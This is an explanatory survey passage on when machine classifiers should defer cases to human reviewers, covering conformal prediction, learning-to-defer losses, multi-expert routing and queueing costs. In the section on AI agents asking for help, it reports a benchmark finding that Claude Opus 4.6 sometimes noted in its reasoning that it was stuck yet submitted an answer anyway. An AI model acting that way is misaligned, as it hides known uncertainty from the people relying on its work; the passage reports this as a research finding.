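A common cut-off works worst for rare cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, studied conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of plausible answers and guarantees that a chosen share of the sets contain the true answer. Cases with exactly one plausible answer go through automatically, and a person decides the others. Across 15 datasets, with a target of 90%, the sets contained the true answer for an average of only 30.5% of rare-class cases with a common cut-off, compared with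 92.2% with separate cut-offs. The common cut-off can still meet the target because the guarantee covers all cases together. In the claims example, the guarantee could hold even if the machine gave "valid" as the only plausible answer for every bad claim. The 92.2% doesn't measure how often the machine is right, because a set listing both answers also contains the true one.

Some methods train a second model to estimate when the first one is wrong. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, such a model ranked the river machine's errors slightly better than the machine's own confidence did, but it led to worse decisions. With a simulated perfect reviewer, Chow's rule cost the equivalent of 0.416 reviews per day and the error model 0.567. Adjusting the machine's cut-off to the costs, without any review, cost 0.596. The error model had to recognise risks of around 1% after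 training on only 1,195 days.

When the researchers deliberately made the machine overconfident, the ranking of the two methods reversed, with a cost of 1.478 for Chow's rule and 0.566 for the error model. Across 12 ordinary classifiers, the error model beat Chow's rule on six. A much simpler correction of the machine's confidence, made separately for each predicted class, also beat Chow's rule on six. The error model's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from recalibration.

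A machine can also be highly confident about a kind of case that was not in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting ambiguous cases from rejecting novel ones, and Chow's rule handles only the ambiguous ones. The river machine's error rate was between 34% and 83% at ten other measuring stations, but Chow's rule referred no more than 36% of days at any of them. A separate check on how far each day's data lay from the training data flagged every day at every station. Sending every case to a perfect reviewer is a sensible fallback, and it had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations.

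### The person's error on each case

The claims example gives the caseworker the same two error rates on every claim. Suppose caseworkers find one type of claim harder, perhaps because it involves foreign income records, and they miss half the bad ones and wrongly refuse a fifth of the valid ones. If such a claim has a 20% chance of being bad, the expected cost is 200 if the office pays it and 184 if a caseworker reviews it. The review saves 16, slightly less than reviewing an ordinary claim with only a 5% chance of being bad. If caseworkers missed 60% of the bad ones, the office would do better to leave the claim to the machine, even if the machine was unsure about it.

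In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat automation as the problem of choosing which cases the algorithm handles alone, then dividing a fixed budget of human effort among the rest to minimize total loss. They give each case a triage score, the estimated human error minus the estimated machine error, and assign the cases with the highest scores to the algorithm.

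Their data were photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The decision was whether the patient needed a specialist. Each test photograph had grades from many individual doctors and a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. They treated the agreed grade as correct, so they could estimate how often doctors erred on each photograph. They then trained two small neural networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's.

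Doctors working alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and the algorithm alone had 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the overall rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm was better on average, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. The division also freed doctors' time, so several could grade each remaining photograph and decide by majority vote. Sorting by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, but predicting the errors of both did better. Sorting by the true difference in error rates, which nobody would know in practice, did better still. Raghu and colleagues conclude that predicting errors may now deserve more effort than improving diagnosis further.

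The study measured these gains in error rates and didn't include the cost of the doctors' time. Its smallest budget was an average of one grade per photograph. For 10,000 photographs, reducing the error rate from 4% to 3.5% would prevent 50 errors and use at least 10,000 grades, or at least 200 grades per error prevented. A hospital would have to decide whether preventing an error was worth paying for that many grades.

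The study also found groups of photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. Sorting the photographs by uncertainty produced a group containing 35% of the test set, and sorting them by predicted errors produced one containing 44%. An institution that considers a machine's error much worse than a doctor's might still automate such a group. The finding was less secure on a second dataset with noisier grades, where the algorithm made two errors in the first tenth of the photographs in one of three training runs.

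The reviewer has to outperform the machine on the referred cases, so comparing their average error rates can be misleading. The river machine was right on 93% of the days it referred. In the simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. On many of the referred days, an error was unlikely but would have been very expensive. A less accurate reviewer could therefore still reduce the total cost by making less costly mistakes.

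### Diminishing returns from more review

If the office has staff to review only some of the claims in the band, it should start with those where review saves most. In the four groups above, reviewing a claim at 25% saves 199, and reviewing one at 40% saves about 175. When a miss costs more than a false alarm, the most valuable reviews are those near the 29% threshold, whereas a rule that aimed only at accuracy would start with the claims closest to 50%.

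The first 220 reviews reduce the monthly total from 252,000 to 208,220, and the next 580 reduce it to 106,604. After that, each review costs more than it saves. Reviewing the 9,000 safest claims as well would raise the total to 317,744, and adding the last 200 would bring it to 326,000, the cost of using caseworkers alone.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves in general that if the office reviews cases from the largest expected saving to the smallest, each review saves no more than the one before, and the office should stop when the saving reaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't affect the saving from another, which fails if reviewers tire or a queue builds up. It also assumes that the office knows the true savings. In the experiment, where each method had to estimate them, no method was best at every review rate.

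Muric and Minton studied how quickly the returns from human review diminish by simulating 10,000 cases with three spreads of scores and trying 900 pairs of cut-offs on each. They measured success by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when more positive cases are caught with fewer false alarms. When scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 of about 0.93, and further review added progressively less. Small amounts of review sharply reduced the share of positive decisions that were wrong, while the share of positive cases caught rose more gradually.

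Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's own record-matching system, which assigns high confidence scores to nearly all its decisions. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs going to review, and close to 0.99 with less than 5%. They had no record of which pairs truly matched, so they calculated these figures from the scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers always right. An overconfident system would produce equally high estimates, because the calculation would count its confident errors as correct decisions.

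## Training a model to know when to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained their algorithm to read eye photographs before they worked out which photographs the doctors should grade. An algorithm trained this way is trained partly on cases it will never decide. *Learning to defer* methods train a model to choose between predicting and handing the case to a person, and many train the predictions and the choice together.

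Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 difficult claims, 600 from self-employed people and 400 involving foreign income. Its machine is so simple that it can learn only one of two rules. Caseworkers get 99% of the self-employment claims right but only 60% of the foreign-income ones.

| | Self-employment claims right | Foreign-income claims right | Total right, machine alone | Total right, caseworkers decide self-employment claims |
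|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% | 60% | 780 | 834 |
| Rule B | 60% | 95% | 740 | 974 |

If an office trains the machine without considering the caseworkers, the machine will learn rule A, and passing the self-employment claims to caseworkers then gives 834 correct decisions. Rule B is worse for a machine working alone, but combined with caseworkers it gives 974 correct decisions because it is good at the claims they find hard. This problem arises because the machine can't learn both rules. If it could, training it before deciding which claims to pass on wouldn't reduce the number of correct decisions, because the best answer to one claim doesn't depend on who decides the others.

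### The system loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write a single loss for the machine and the person together. The machine has two parts. A classifier *h* gives an answer *h*(*x*) to a case with data *x*, and a rejector *d* equals 1 if the person should decide the case and 0 if the machine should. Let *y* be the correct answer, *e* the person's answer and *r* the price of a review. The system loss is the average over all cases of

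(1 − *d*(*x*)) × loss(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *d*(*x*) × (loss(*e*, *y*) + *r*).

For each case, the sum reduces to the machine's loss if it predicts, or the person's loss plus the fee if it defers. If the person's loss plus the fee were constant, Chow's rule would solve this problem. Most of the research leaves out the fee and uses *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for any error and 0 for a correct answer. The best policy is then to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer.

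The person may know things that are not in *x*, such as what a claimant said by phone. The rejector has to predict from *x* alone when that knowledge will help, so its training data must include the person's answers as well as the correct ones.

The usual training method adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the loss. This doesn't work with this 0-1 loss, because a tiny adjustment normally changes no decision and so leaves the loss the same. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that should lead to the same decisions.

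Madras and colleagues introduced the modern version of the problem in 2018. Their surrogate weights the classifier's loss by the probability of predicting and the person's loss by the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag tested their own version of this surrogate with a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The model learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero as it fitted them, while the expert's loss did not change, so predicting always appeared to give the lower loss.

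### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more answer. For the claims example, the model produces three scores, for "valid", "bad" and "defer", and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes whichever option has the largest share. The surrogate loss for one training case is

−log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

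The first term rewards the model for giving a larger share to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving a larger share to deferral, but only on cases the person got right. When the person was wrong, the second term is zero, which leaves the loss used to train ordinary classifiers.

The effect can be worked out by hand. Take ten past claims that look identical to the machine. Seven were valid and three were bad, and a caseworker judged nine of them correctly. The total loss is

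−7 log(share of "valid") − 3 log(share of "bad") − 9 log(share of "defer").

Because the shares must add up to 1, the total is smallest when they are in the ratio 7:3:9. That gives about 37% to "valid", 16% to "bad" and 47% to "defer", so the machine passes such claims to a caseworker. If the caseworker had judged only six of the ten correctly, the ratio would be 7:3:6 and the machine would pay. In general, "defer" gets the largest share exactly when the person is right more often than the machine's best answer, and deferring in just those cases minimises errors.

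The surrogate is *consistent* if whatever minimises it also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that it is consistent for a model that can represent any pattern of scores and has, in effect, unlimited data. The proof doesn't cover a model too simple for the task, and it doesn't establish how accurate a model will be after training on a particular number of cases.

Their first experiment used artificial data built much like the example of the two rules. It had two groups of cases, a model that could draw only straight boundaries, and a simulated expert who was strong on one group. Over 200 trials, their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, in which one model learns the task, another learns when the expert is right, and the more confident of the two decides who answers. But this gain came from a modified loss that dropped the first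 term on cases the expert got right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that this modification gives up consistency. The unmodified loss has a proof of consistency, but it did no better than separate training, even in the setting that best motivates joint training, because it still pushed the simple model to fit both groups.

The unmodified loss did better on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest, joint training beat separate training by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap grew to 7.8 points (70.1% versus 62.3%), partly because separate training had to fit two networks to the same few images.

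Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an expert by sampling from the labels that crowdworkers had given to each CIFAR-10 test image. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate training, but the joint system deferred to the expert on about 48% of the images and the separate one on about 21%. Each error avoided therefore took about 23 extra human answers. At the claims example's price of 20 per review, that would be about 460 per error, which is more than the office loses by wrongly refusing a claim but less than it loses by paying a bad one. The comparison can't show which system is cheaper, because neither included a price for asking the expert.

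### Estimating whether the person will be right

The referral band depends on how likely the reviewer is to err, so an office would want the trained model to output that probability. The extra-class loss makes it hard to obtain reliably. In the example above, the share of "defer" was 9/19, although the caseworker was right nine times out of ten. Dividing that share by the remaining 10/19 recovers the 90%. But if training ends slightly off target and "defer" gets a share of 60%, the same calculation gives a 150% chance that the caseworker is right.

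Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The calculation gave a probability above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual frequency was 7.58 percentage points.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative, known as *one-versus-all*, splits the problem into separate yes-or-no questions. For a claim, these are whether it is valid, whether it is bad and whether the caseworker will judge it correctly. Each question has its own output between 0 and 1, and training raises the third output when the caseworker was right and lowers it when the caseworker was wrong. For the ten claims, the outputs would settle at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The model still defers when the third output is at least as high as the higher of the other two.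 Verma and Nalisnick prove that this method's loss is also consistent.

In the same simulation, the average gap fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy was at least comparable to that of the extra-class method. One drawback is that the class outputs no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all methods may perform poorly when data are scarce or one class is rare, as in the claims example, where only 5% of claims are bad.

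### Guarantees for limited models

Real models can't represent every pattern of scores, so theorists later studied what a loss guarantees within a given class of models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Mozannar and colleagues that training with the earlier consistent losses can fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule, even when a pair with no errors exists.

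The extra-class formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a perfect pair defers a case that the person gets right. To defer decisively, the model must give "defer" nearly the whole share, which leaves almost nothing for the correct answer. The first term of the loss is then very large, even though the system made the right decision.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study a family of losses that removes this conflict. With a single expert, the loss on a case the person got wrong still depends only on the share given to the correct answer. On a case the person got right, it depends on the combined share of the correct answer and "defer", so the model can put its whole share on either one. If the class contains an error-free pair, minimising such a loss finds one. This holds for classes in which multiplying every score by a constant gives another member of the class, as with linear models and many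 neural networks.

Mao and colleagues extend this guarantee to several experts. For one member of the family, they also prove a bound that doesn't require an error-free pair. It limits how far the system's errors can exceed the lowest level the class allows, and it depends on how well training has minimised the surrogate and on a correction term for the class. This bound is more relevant to a benefits office, where some claims will be too hard for both the machine and the caseworker.

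### Training only the router

A hospital may be unable to retrain a diagnostic model that it bought from a supplier. *Two-stage* training leaves the classifier as it is, treats it as one more expert and trains only a router that chooses who decides each case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a version in which the training loss gives more weight to experts whose cost on a case is lower, and proves that minimising this loss leads to the lowest-cost choices. A fixed classifier can't specialise, so the office with rule A would keep rule A.

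CoDoC, a medical deferral system from 2023, also worked with an existing model. It used the confidence scores of a predictive AI tool to combine the tool's strengths with those of radiologists, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. That paper describes a later system for judging liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the liver model was better at diagnosing early scarring, a difference that a decision rule could use. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

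In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested two-stage deferral on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings into one composite expert. The router chose between the AI and this expert for each of 14 conditions. At best it was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone, compared with 91.9% for the radiologists alone.

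Sun and colleagues then gave the router a third option of passing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred, compared with 92.3% when radiologists saw the AI's output in every case. The best routers were ordinary networks trained with a simple loss to predict whether each reader would be right. Routers trained with the surrogate loss that has formal guarantees reached at most 94.4%.

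One of the routers that scored 97.5% received only the condition in question as input. With only 14 possible inputs, that router amounts to a table that names a reader for each condition, so a hospital might get most of this benefit without a learned model. The 97.5% was also the highest figure among 40 combinations of method and inputs, and a composite of several radiologists may be more consistent than any one of them. On two larger sets of X-rays, ordinary deferral did beat the AI and the radiologists, reaching 95.0% and 95.3%. The radiologists' unaided readings in those sets were real, but the researchers simulated both the AI and the radiologists' AI-assisted readings.

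Even studies with real annotations usually take them from people who didn't know a machine had passed them the case. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which hands difficult parts of a medical image to experts, uses synthetic annotations and existing annotations by clinicians in place of the corrections experts would make in practice.

### Choosing among several experts

An office with several caseworkers can add a "defer" option for each of them. The extra-class loss then has an additional term for each caseworker who judged the claim correctly. If two colleagues join the caseworker in the earlier example, and each also gets nine of the ten claims right, the best shares are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 9 : 9 : 9. The share of "valid" falls from 37% to 19%, even though the claims are the same.

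The largest share still belongs to a good choice, so the loss remains consistent. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that training can still suffer. A case that three caseworkers got right has four times as much weight in adjusting the model's scores as a case that all of them got wrong, which reduces the emphasis on the claims where the machine is most needed.

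One proposed remedy rewards only the correct expert who already has the highest score. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the score of every other expert who was right. An expert who starts slightly ahead can pull further ahead simply because of that lead, and a specialist in a rare type of claim may stop being used. They also criticise the member of Mao and colleagues' family that has the general bound, because it rewards the total share given to acceptable choices without ranking the experts among them.

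Their own loss keeps ordinary class probabilities, which add up to 1, and gives each expert a separate output between 0 and 1, as the one-versus-all method does. In the example, the classes would get 0.7 and 0.3 and each caseworker 0.9, however many caseworkers there were. In synthetic tests, this loss preserved rare specialists.

### The cost of expert labels

Standard training needs every expert's answer on every training case. If ten caseworkers each read 10,000 past claims at 20 a file, the office would spend 2,000,000 before it could use the system. That is about six times the monthly cost of having caseworkers decide everything.

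*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training by asking at most one expert about each case. Its algorithm keeps a set of routing rules that are still plausible given the answers so far. For each case, it picks an expert at random and asks that expert with a probability that depends on how much the plausible rules disagree. When it does ask, it gives more weight to cases that had a lower chance of being asked about, which keeps the estimated loss correct on average.

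On ten public datasets with simulated experts, the method matched the accuracy of full training with less than 40% of the usual queries. The saving grows with the number of experts, because the method queries at most one expert per case. With ten caseworkers, the office would pay at most 200,000 for 10,000 readings. But each simulated expert was always right on one class and guessed on the others, a pattern that is much easier to detect than the scattered errors of trained staff.

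The same doubt applies to methods that start with very few labels. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the expert's errors and used its predictions to fill in missing expert labels. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) fills in labels for ten synthetic experts, in tests with as few as 20 real labels for each. It reports results close to those with complete labels, but every synthetic expert was always correct on a fixed set of classes.

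In the claims example, the office would learn very little about a caseworker from twenty labels. At a base rate of 5%, twenty claims contain one bad claim on average, and the caseworker misses only one bad claim in ten. The office would need about 2,000 readings from the same caseworker, costing 40,000, to observe ten misses. Learning which kinds of bad claims the caseworker misses would take many more readings.

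### Experts who change

A person's accuracy may drift during a session or over a career, but the usual training methods assume it is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes the decision to defer depend on the person's recent record. The model carries information forward from one case to the next, including whether the person was right when last consulted.

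They first simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators over time. The method beat standard learning to defer by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. They then replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, and the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Only the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The similar results matter because real errors depend on the image as well as the time, and the simulation had left out the effect of the image.

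Most of the gain came from a pattern learned in training, such as a fall in accuracy late in the session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the person's answers, the simulated results fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the expected pattern, but even with a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy, it contributed only 0.58 points for one annotator. The system also gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a caseworker after a bad week, it has no way to detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

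### Real costs in place of 0-1 loss

Nearly all these experiments count all errors equally. In the claims example, a machine that minimised errors, with no fee for review, would defer every claim with a probability of being bad between about 2% and 91%. To minimise cost, it would defer only those between 3% and 76%. Minimising errors would therefore also send caseworkers the 200 near-certain refusals, which are cheaper to leave to the machine.

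The theory can handle unequal costs. Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate loss weights the logarithm of each option's share by how much less that option costs than the most expensive one. For a valid claim that a caseworker would judge correctly, paying costs 0, refusing 400 and deferring 20, so the weights are 400, 0 and 380. For a bad claim that the caseworker would catch, paying has a weight of 0, refusing 1,000 and deferring 980. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is also consistent. DeSalvo and colleagues allow a separate charge for each expert's time and a separate weight on each expert's errors.

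When the two kinds of error have different costs, it isn't enough to estimate whether the caseworker will be right, as the one-versus-all method does. The office would need to know how likely each kind of error is, which is difficult to estimate for misses because they are rare and few labelled cases include one.

Minimising total error can also leave the errors concentrated on one group. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language, using a simulated expert. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 22.6 percentage points. The expert's gap was 3 points. When separately trained models chose who decided each tweet, the whole system's gap was 44.9 points. Joint training did not significantly reduce it.

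### When AI agents ask for help

A language-model agent working on a long task can defer many times, and it often needs only a missing fact from the person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measure whether agents notice such gaps. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 database and programming tasks. The agents could ask for help through a tool, where another language model stood in for the human and answered only questions that targeted one of those details.

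With full information, four leading models of early 2026 solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model solved a little under 40% of the database tasks, and the best on the programming tasks solved only about one in ten. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions covered 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 61%, with a little over half of Claude's questions being relevant. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

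Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. By the same reasoning as the action threshold, a question is worth asking under these values when it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a reward for the share of gaps it found, which lowers that threshold somewhat. The trained model asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions about programming. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty, whereas the benchmark's own score weights finding gaps and avoiding needless questions equally.

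Strong models can defer selectively when they can see that the person has an advantage. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person in a small maze with a shared target. On each turn, the model could move its own marker or let the person move theirs. Three models that almost always solved such mazes alone nearly always moved their own marker first when their route was shorter or the two routes were equally long. When the person's route was shorter, they involved the person in 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, showed no such pattern. The human players were four of the paper's authors, and the models could see the whole maze and work out both distances.

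In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 tasks in which an agent makes a plan and a person knows facts that are missing from the records. For each fact, they calculated how much even the safest plan could lose if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true. If that loss is zero, asking about the fact can't improve the plan. They paired useful facts with similar ones that made no difference. In one task, the plan changes if the first vehicle must return by 10:00 but stays the same if the second must return by 10:40.

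When the agents had to ask for missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of similar but irrelevant ones. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the relevant facts, even though it asked about 11 questions per task.

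Asking was harder in these tests than it would be in many offices, because the person could answer only questions about a specific object. An agent that asked whether there were any other constraints would learn nothing. Tang and colleagues simulated the person and adjusted the simulation to match 79 sessions with 19 real participants. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Tests with ordinary simulated users can therefore make it look too easy for an agent to guess first and wait for a correction.

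## Limited reviewers and the cost of delay

The referral band is based on a fixed cost per review, 20 in the claims example, however many claims the machine refers. That suits an office that can buy reviews one at a time. Most offices have a fixed team instead, and when the team is busy, each extra referral makes the claims behind it wait longer. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that this waiting is the true cost of using the team, and that research on learning to defer has largely ignored it.

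### The price of one more referral

In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random, one server handles them in turn, and the time each case takes varies randomly around an average. A case then spends an average of

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

days in the queue, including the review itself, where capacity and arrivals are both cases per day.

Suppose caseworkers review the machine's 780 refusals over 20 working days, or 39 a day, and can handle 40 a day. The average wait is one day, but it rises to ten days if referrals increase to 39.9 a day. If each day's wait costs 5, whoever bears it, the monthly cost of delay rises from 780 × 1 × 5 = 3,900 to 798 × 10 × 5 = 39,900. The 18 extra referrals add 36,000, or 2,000 each, which is a hundred times the nominal cost of a review.

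The daily delay bill is 5 × arrivals / (capacity − arrivals). Differentiating it with respect to arrivals gives the delay cost of one more referral:

5 × capacity / (capacity − arrivals)².

At 39 a day, this comes to 200. Only 5 of that is for the added claim's own day in the queue, and the other 195 is for the extra time other claims have to wait. Economists call this kind of cost a *shadow price* because it measures what a unit of scarce capacity is worth, even though no one is charged for it.

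| Referrals a day | Average wait in days | Monthly delay bill | Delay cost of one more referral | Referral band at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 300 | 2 | 3% to 75% |
| 36 | 0.25 | 900 | 12.50 | 4% to 73% |
| 38 | 0.5 | 1,900 | 50 | 9% to 65% |
| 39 | 1 | 3,900 | 200 | 25% to 35% |
| 39.5 | 2 | 7,900 | 800 | None |
| 39.9 | 10 | 39,900 | 20,000 | None |

These are long-run averages, which a queue this close to capacity takes years to reach. If the office sent 18 extra claims in one month and then went back to 39 a day, each extra claim would cost between 200 and 250 in delay. The figure of 2,000 applies to an office that sends 798 claims every month.

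The wait also depends on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the wait before a review starts is proportional to (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. In the simplest queue, *v* is 1. If every review took the same time, *v* would be 0 and the wait would be half as long.

A tool that reduces the average time per task can therefore make the queue longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the check and comes back as extra work. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while *v* rises from 0.10 to 1.25. For a team that would be busy half the time working by hand, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with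 the AI. For a team that would be busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3.1 hours with the AI. The AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not data from real workers.

### Narrowing the referral band

The last column of the table shows the band when the cost of a review includes the delay cost as well as the 20 for the work. At 38 referrals a day, a review costs 70 in total and the band runs from 9% to 65%. Above about 39.1 referrals a day, no claim is worth adding to the queue.

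The original referral band, which covered claims with a 3% to 76% chance of being bad, contained 800 claims a month. That is 40 a day, exactly the team's capacity, so the queue would grow without limit. When the cost of waiting is included, the office should refer all 220 claims with a 25% chance of being bad and about 559 of the 580 with a 40% chance. The machine should refuse the remaining 21. The expected monthly cost is then about 114,000, compared with 106,604 when waiting was assumed to cost nothing.

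The office can do better by checking the length of the queue each time a claim arrives. With 39 arrivals and 40 reviews a day, a queue shrinks by an average of one claim a day. A claim that joins *n* others keeps the queue one claim longer for about *n* + 1 days, at a cost of 5(*n* + 1). Reviewing a claim at 40% saves about 175 after the cost of the work, so it is worthwhile only if the queue has 34 claims or fewer. For a claim at 25%, which saves 199, the limit is 38. This calculation slightly overstates the cost of adding a claim to a long queue, because an office that followed the rule would also refer fewer later claims until the queue shortened.

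Wang and Rachev solve a fuller version, in which the machine also switches between reliable and unreliable periods. The best policy refers a case when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the review fee plus the shadow price of a longer queue. They prove that the risk threshold for referral rises with the backlog. An unreliable period has two opposing effects on this threshold. It makes the machine's errors more costly, which favours more referrals, but it also means that more high-risk cases are coming, which makes review capacity more valuable. The threshold falls if the first effect is larger, as Wang and Rachev assume.

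The policy was tested on a simulated moderation service that received ten tasks a minute and had five reviewers, each of whom could handle 1.2 tasks a minute and never made a mistake. The machine alternated between reliable periods averaging 20 minutes and unreliable periods averaging five, during which its errors cost twice as much. The cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that responded only to the queue, and 26.05 with the full policy. Responding to reliability as well as the queue reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

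The fixed threshold was a weak baseline, however, because it left the five reviewers nearly idle, with an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. On the paper's parameters, reviewing nothing would cost about 64 a minute. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would refer about 42% of tasks and cost about 23 a minute, even with a capacity of 6 tasks a minute. (The paper gives the capacity as 7.5, but five reviewers at 1.2 each make 6.) If the reported costs are also per minute, as they appear to be, this fixed threshold would cost less than all three policies. The proof that the threshold should rise with the queue doesn't depend on the simulation, but the reported 55% saving is not a reliable estimate of how much raising it would save.

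A higher threshold also means less checking when risky drafts are more common. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the share of risky drafts rises while the number of tasks stays the same. Risky drafts need more attention, so reviewer time becomes scarcer. As a result, the risk above which a reviewer should check a draft rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers who skip more checks under pressure may therefore be responding sensibly to the queue rather than becoming complacent. Whether the result is acceptable depends on whether the model assigns the right cost to a missed error.

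The same trade-off affects an institution that sets a target instead of a price. When there are too few reviewers, the conformal method that Singh and colleagues studied raises the allowed error rate until the team can handle the referrals. In a busy week, the guarantee that 90% of answer sets contain the correct answer might drop to 85%. This works only up to a point, because a high allowed error rate can leave some answer sets empty, and those cases also go to a person.

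### Which case to review next

When reviews differ in length, the office should rank cases by cost saved per minute of review. Suppose reviewing an ordinary claim takes 12 minutes and saves 175, while reviewing a complicated one takes an hour and saves 300. In that hour, a caseworker could review five ordinary claims and save 875.

The same principle sets the order of review when delay costs more for some cases than for others. Suppose one claim costs 20 for each day it waits and takes 30 minutes to review, and another costs 5 a day and takes six minutes. The office should review the second claim first because it has the higher delay cost per minute of review and holds up the other claim for only six minutes.

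Much of the harm from waiting depends on what happens to the case in the meantime. An office can hold a claim unpaid until a caseworker reads it, or it can make a provisional payment. Suppose a valid claim costs 5 for each day it goes unpaid, and a bad claim costs 10 for each day it is provisionally paid. If a claim has a 25% chance of being bad, the expected daily cost is 3.75 if it is held and 2.50 if it is provisionally paid. At 40%, holding it costs 3 and paying it costs 4. The office should pay provisionally when the probability that the claim is bad is below 5/(5 + 10), or about 33%. This is the action threshold calculated with daily costs instead of final ones, so the best provisional decision can differ from the decision the machine would make if no review were coming.

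Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, combine provisional machine decisions with a queue for human review. Reviewers cannot check every post. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, the machine keeps or removes each post at once, and its decision stands until a reviewer reverses it. A wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's life, so review is worth more for a post that people will see for weeks than for one they will see for only an hour.

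Their policy estimates the harm that review could prevent over a post's lifetime and compares it with the congestion the post would cause, measured by the number of similar posts already waiting. It queues the post for review if the weighted harm is larger. Reviewers then review the type of post with the most cases waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

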